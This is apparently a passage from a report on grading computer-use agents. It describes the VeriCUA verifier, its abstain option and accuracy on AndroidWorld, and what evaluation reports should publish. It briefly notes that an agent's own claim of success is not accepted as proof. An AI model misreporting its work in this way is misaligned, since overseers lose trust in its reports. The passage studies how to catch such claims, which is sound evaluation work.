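A grader that must mark every run as a success or a failure will sometimes guess. VeriCUA can answer "success", "fail" or "abstain". It is an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash, and it runs after the agent under test has finished. It explores the phone or computer to learn where the relevant apps store their data. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and looks for evidence on each one by inspecting the screen or reading files and databases.

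If the task was to save a note, for example, VeriCUA can check whether the file exists and contains the right text. It can use the agent's claim to have saved the note to decide where to look, but not to confirm that the requirement was met. VeriCUA reports success if it has confirmed every essential requirement, and failure if at least two separate checks contradict one of them. Otherwise, it abstains.

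On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, VeriCUA gave a verdict in 82% of cases, and 95.1% of those verdicts matched the official state check. When Sun and colleagues count its abstentions as "fail", its accuracy is 90.5%. That is a fairer number than 95.1% to set against the 82.4% accuracy of checking programs that a model wrote for each task, because those programs had to give a verdict in every case. A model that saw only the final screenshot scored 78.4%.

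The published rates imply these counts:

| VeriCUA's verdict | Official check: success | Official check: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 29 | 3 |
| Fail | 0 | 29 |
| Abstain | 4 | 9 |

How an evaluator treats the 13 undecided runs also affects the tested agent's score. The agent succeeded in 33 of 74 runs, or 45%, by the official check. If the evaluator used VeriCUA's verdicts and counted undecided runs as failures, the agent's success rate would be 43%. Leaving them out would raise it to 52%, because most of the undecided runs were failures. The evaluator could instead send those 13 runs to a person.

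The grader VeriCUA decided 45% of the cases when it could look only at the screen. Letting it also read files and databases raised this to 82% without increasing false passes. But it used about 39,000 tokens per run, more than twice as many as the generated programs.

VeriCUA abstains only when it has access to the machine. When it works from a recording, it falls back on a quick initial judgement for anything it can't settle, which happened in 23% of the recorded runs from WebArena, a set of web tasks. Readers can't tell these verdicts from the others unless the report counts them separately.

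### What a report should publish

Readers can recompute a score under a different rule only if they have the counts behind it. For each category, a report should give at least the following, shown here for the agent that left out the ANSWER line:

| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong answer | 15 | 0 |
| Abstention | 10 | 0 |
| Grader could not decide | 0 | 0 |

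These counts are enough to calculate all four sets of scores in the earlier example. If the tasks had other rules, the report should also split the counts by whether each run obeyed them. It should state which replies count as abstentions and reproduce the exact prompt, including any answer line.

The report should list every excluded task or run with the reason. Walters and colleagues explain, for example, that they withdrew eight of 233 facts, four because the old or new value was malformed. Exclusions can also affect one model far more than others. In one part of *HALLMARK*, technical errors left DeepSeek-R1 without an answer on 180 of 831 references. Its false-alarm rate there was 30 points lower than in the main set, but that rate covers only the 651 references that the model answered.

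The report should name any language model used for grading and include how often people agreed with it, separately for passes and faults. In ShellBench, annotators agreed with the judge less often when it marked a safety failure than when it marked a pass, and a combined rate would have hidden the size of that difference.
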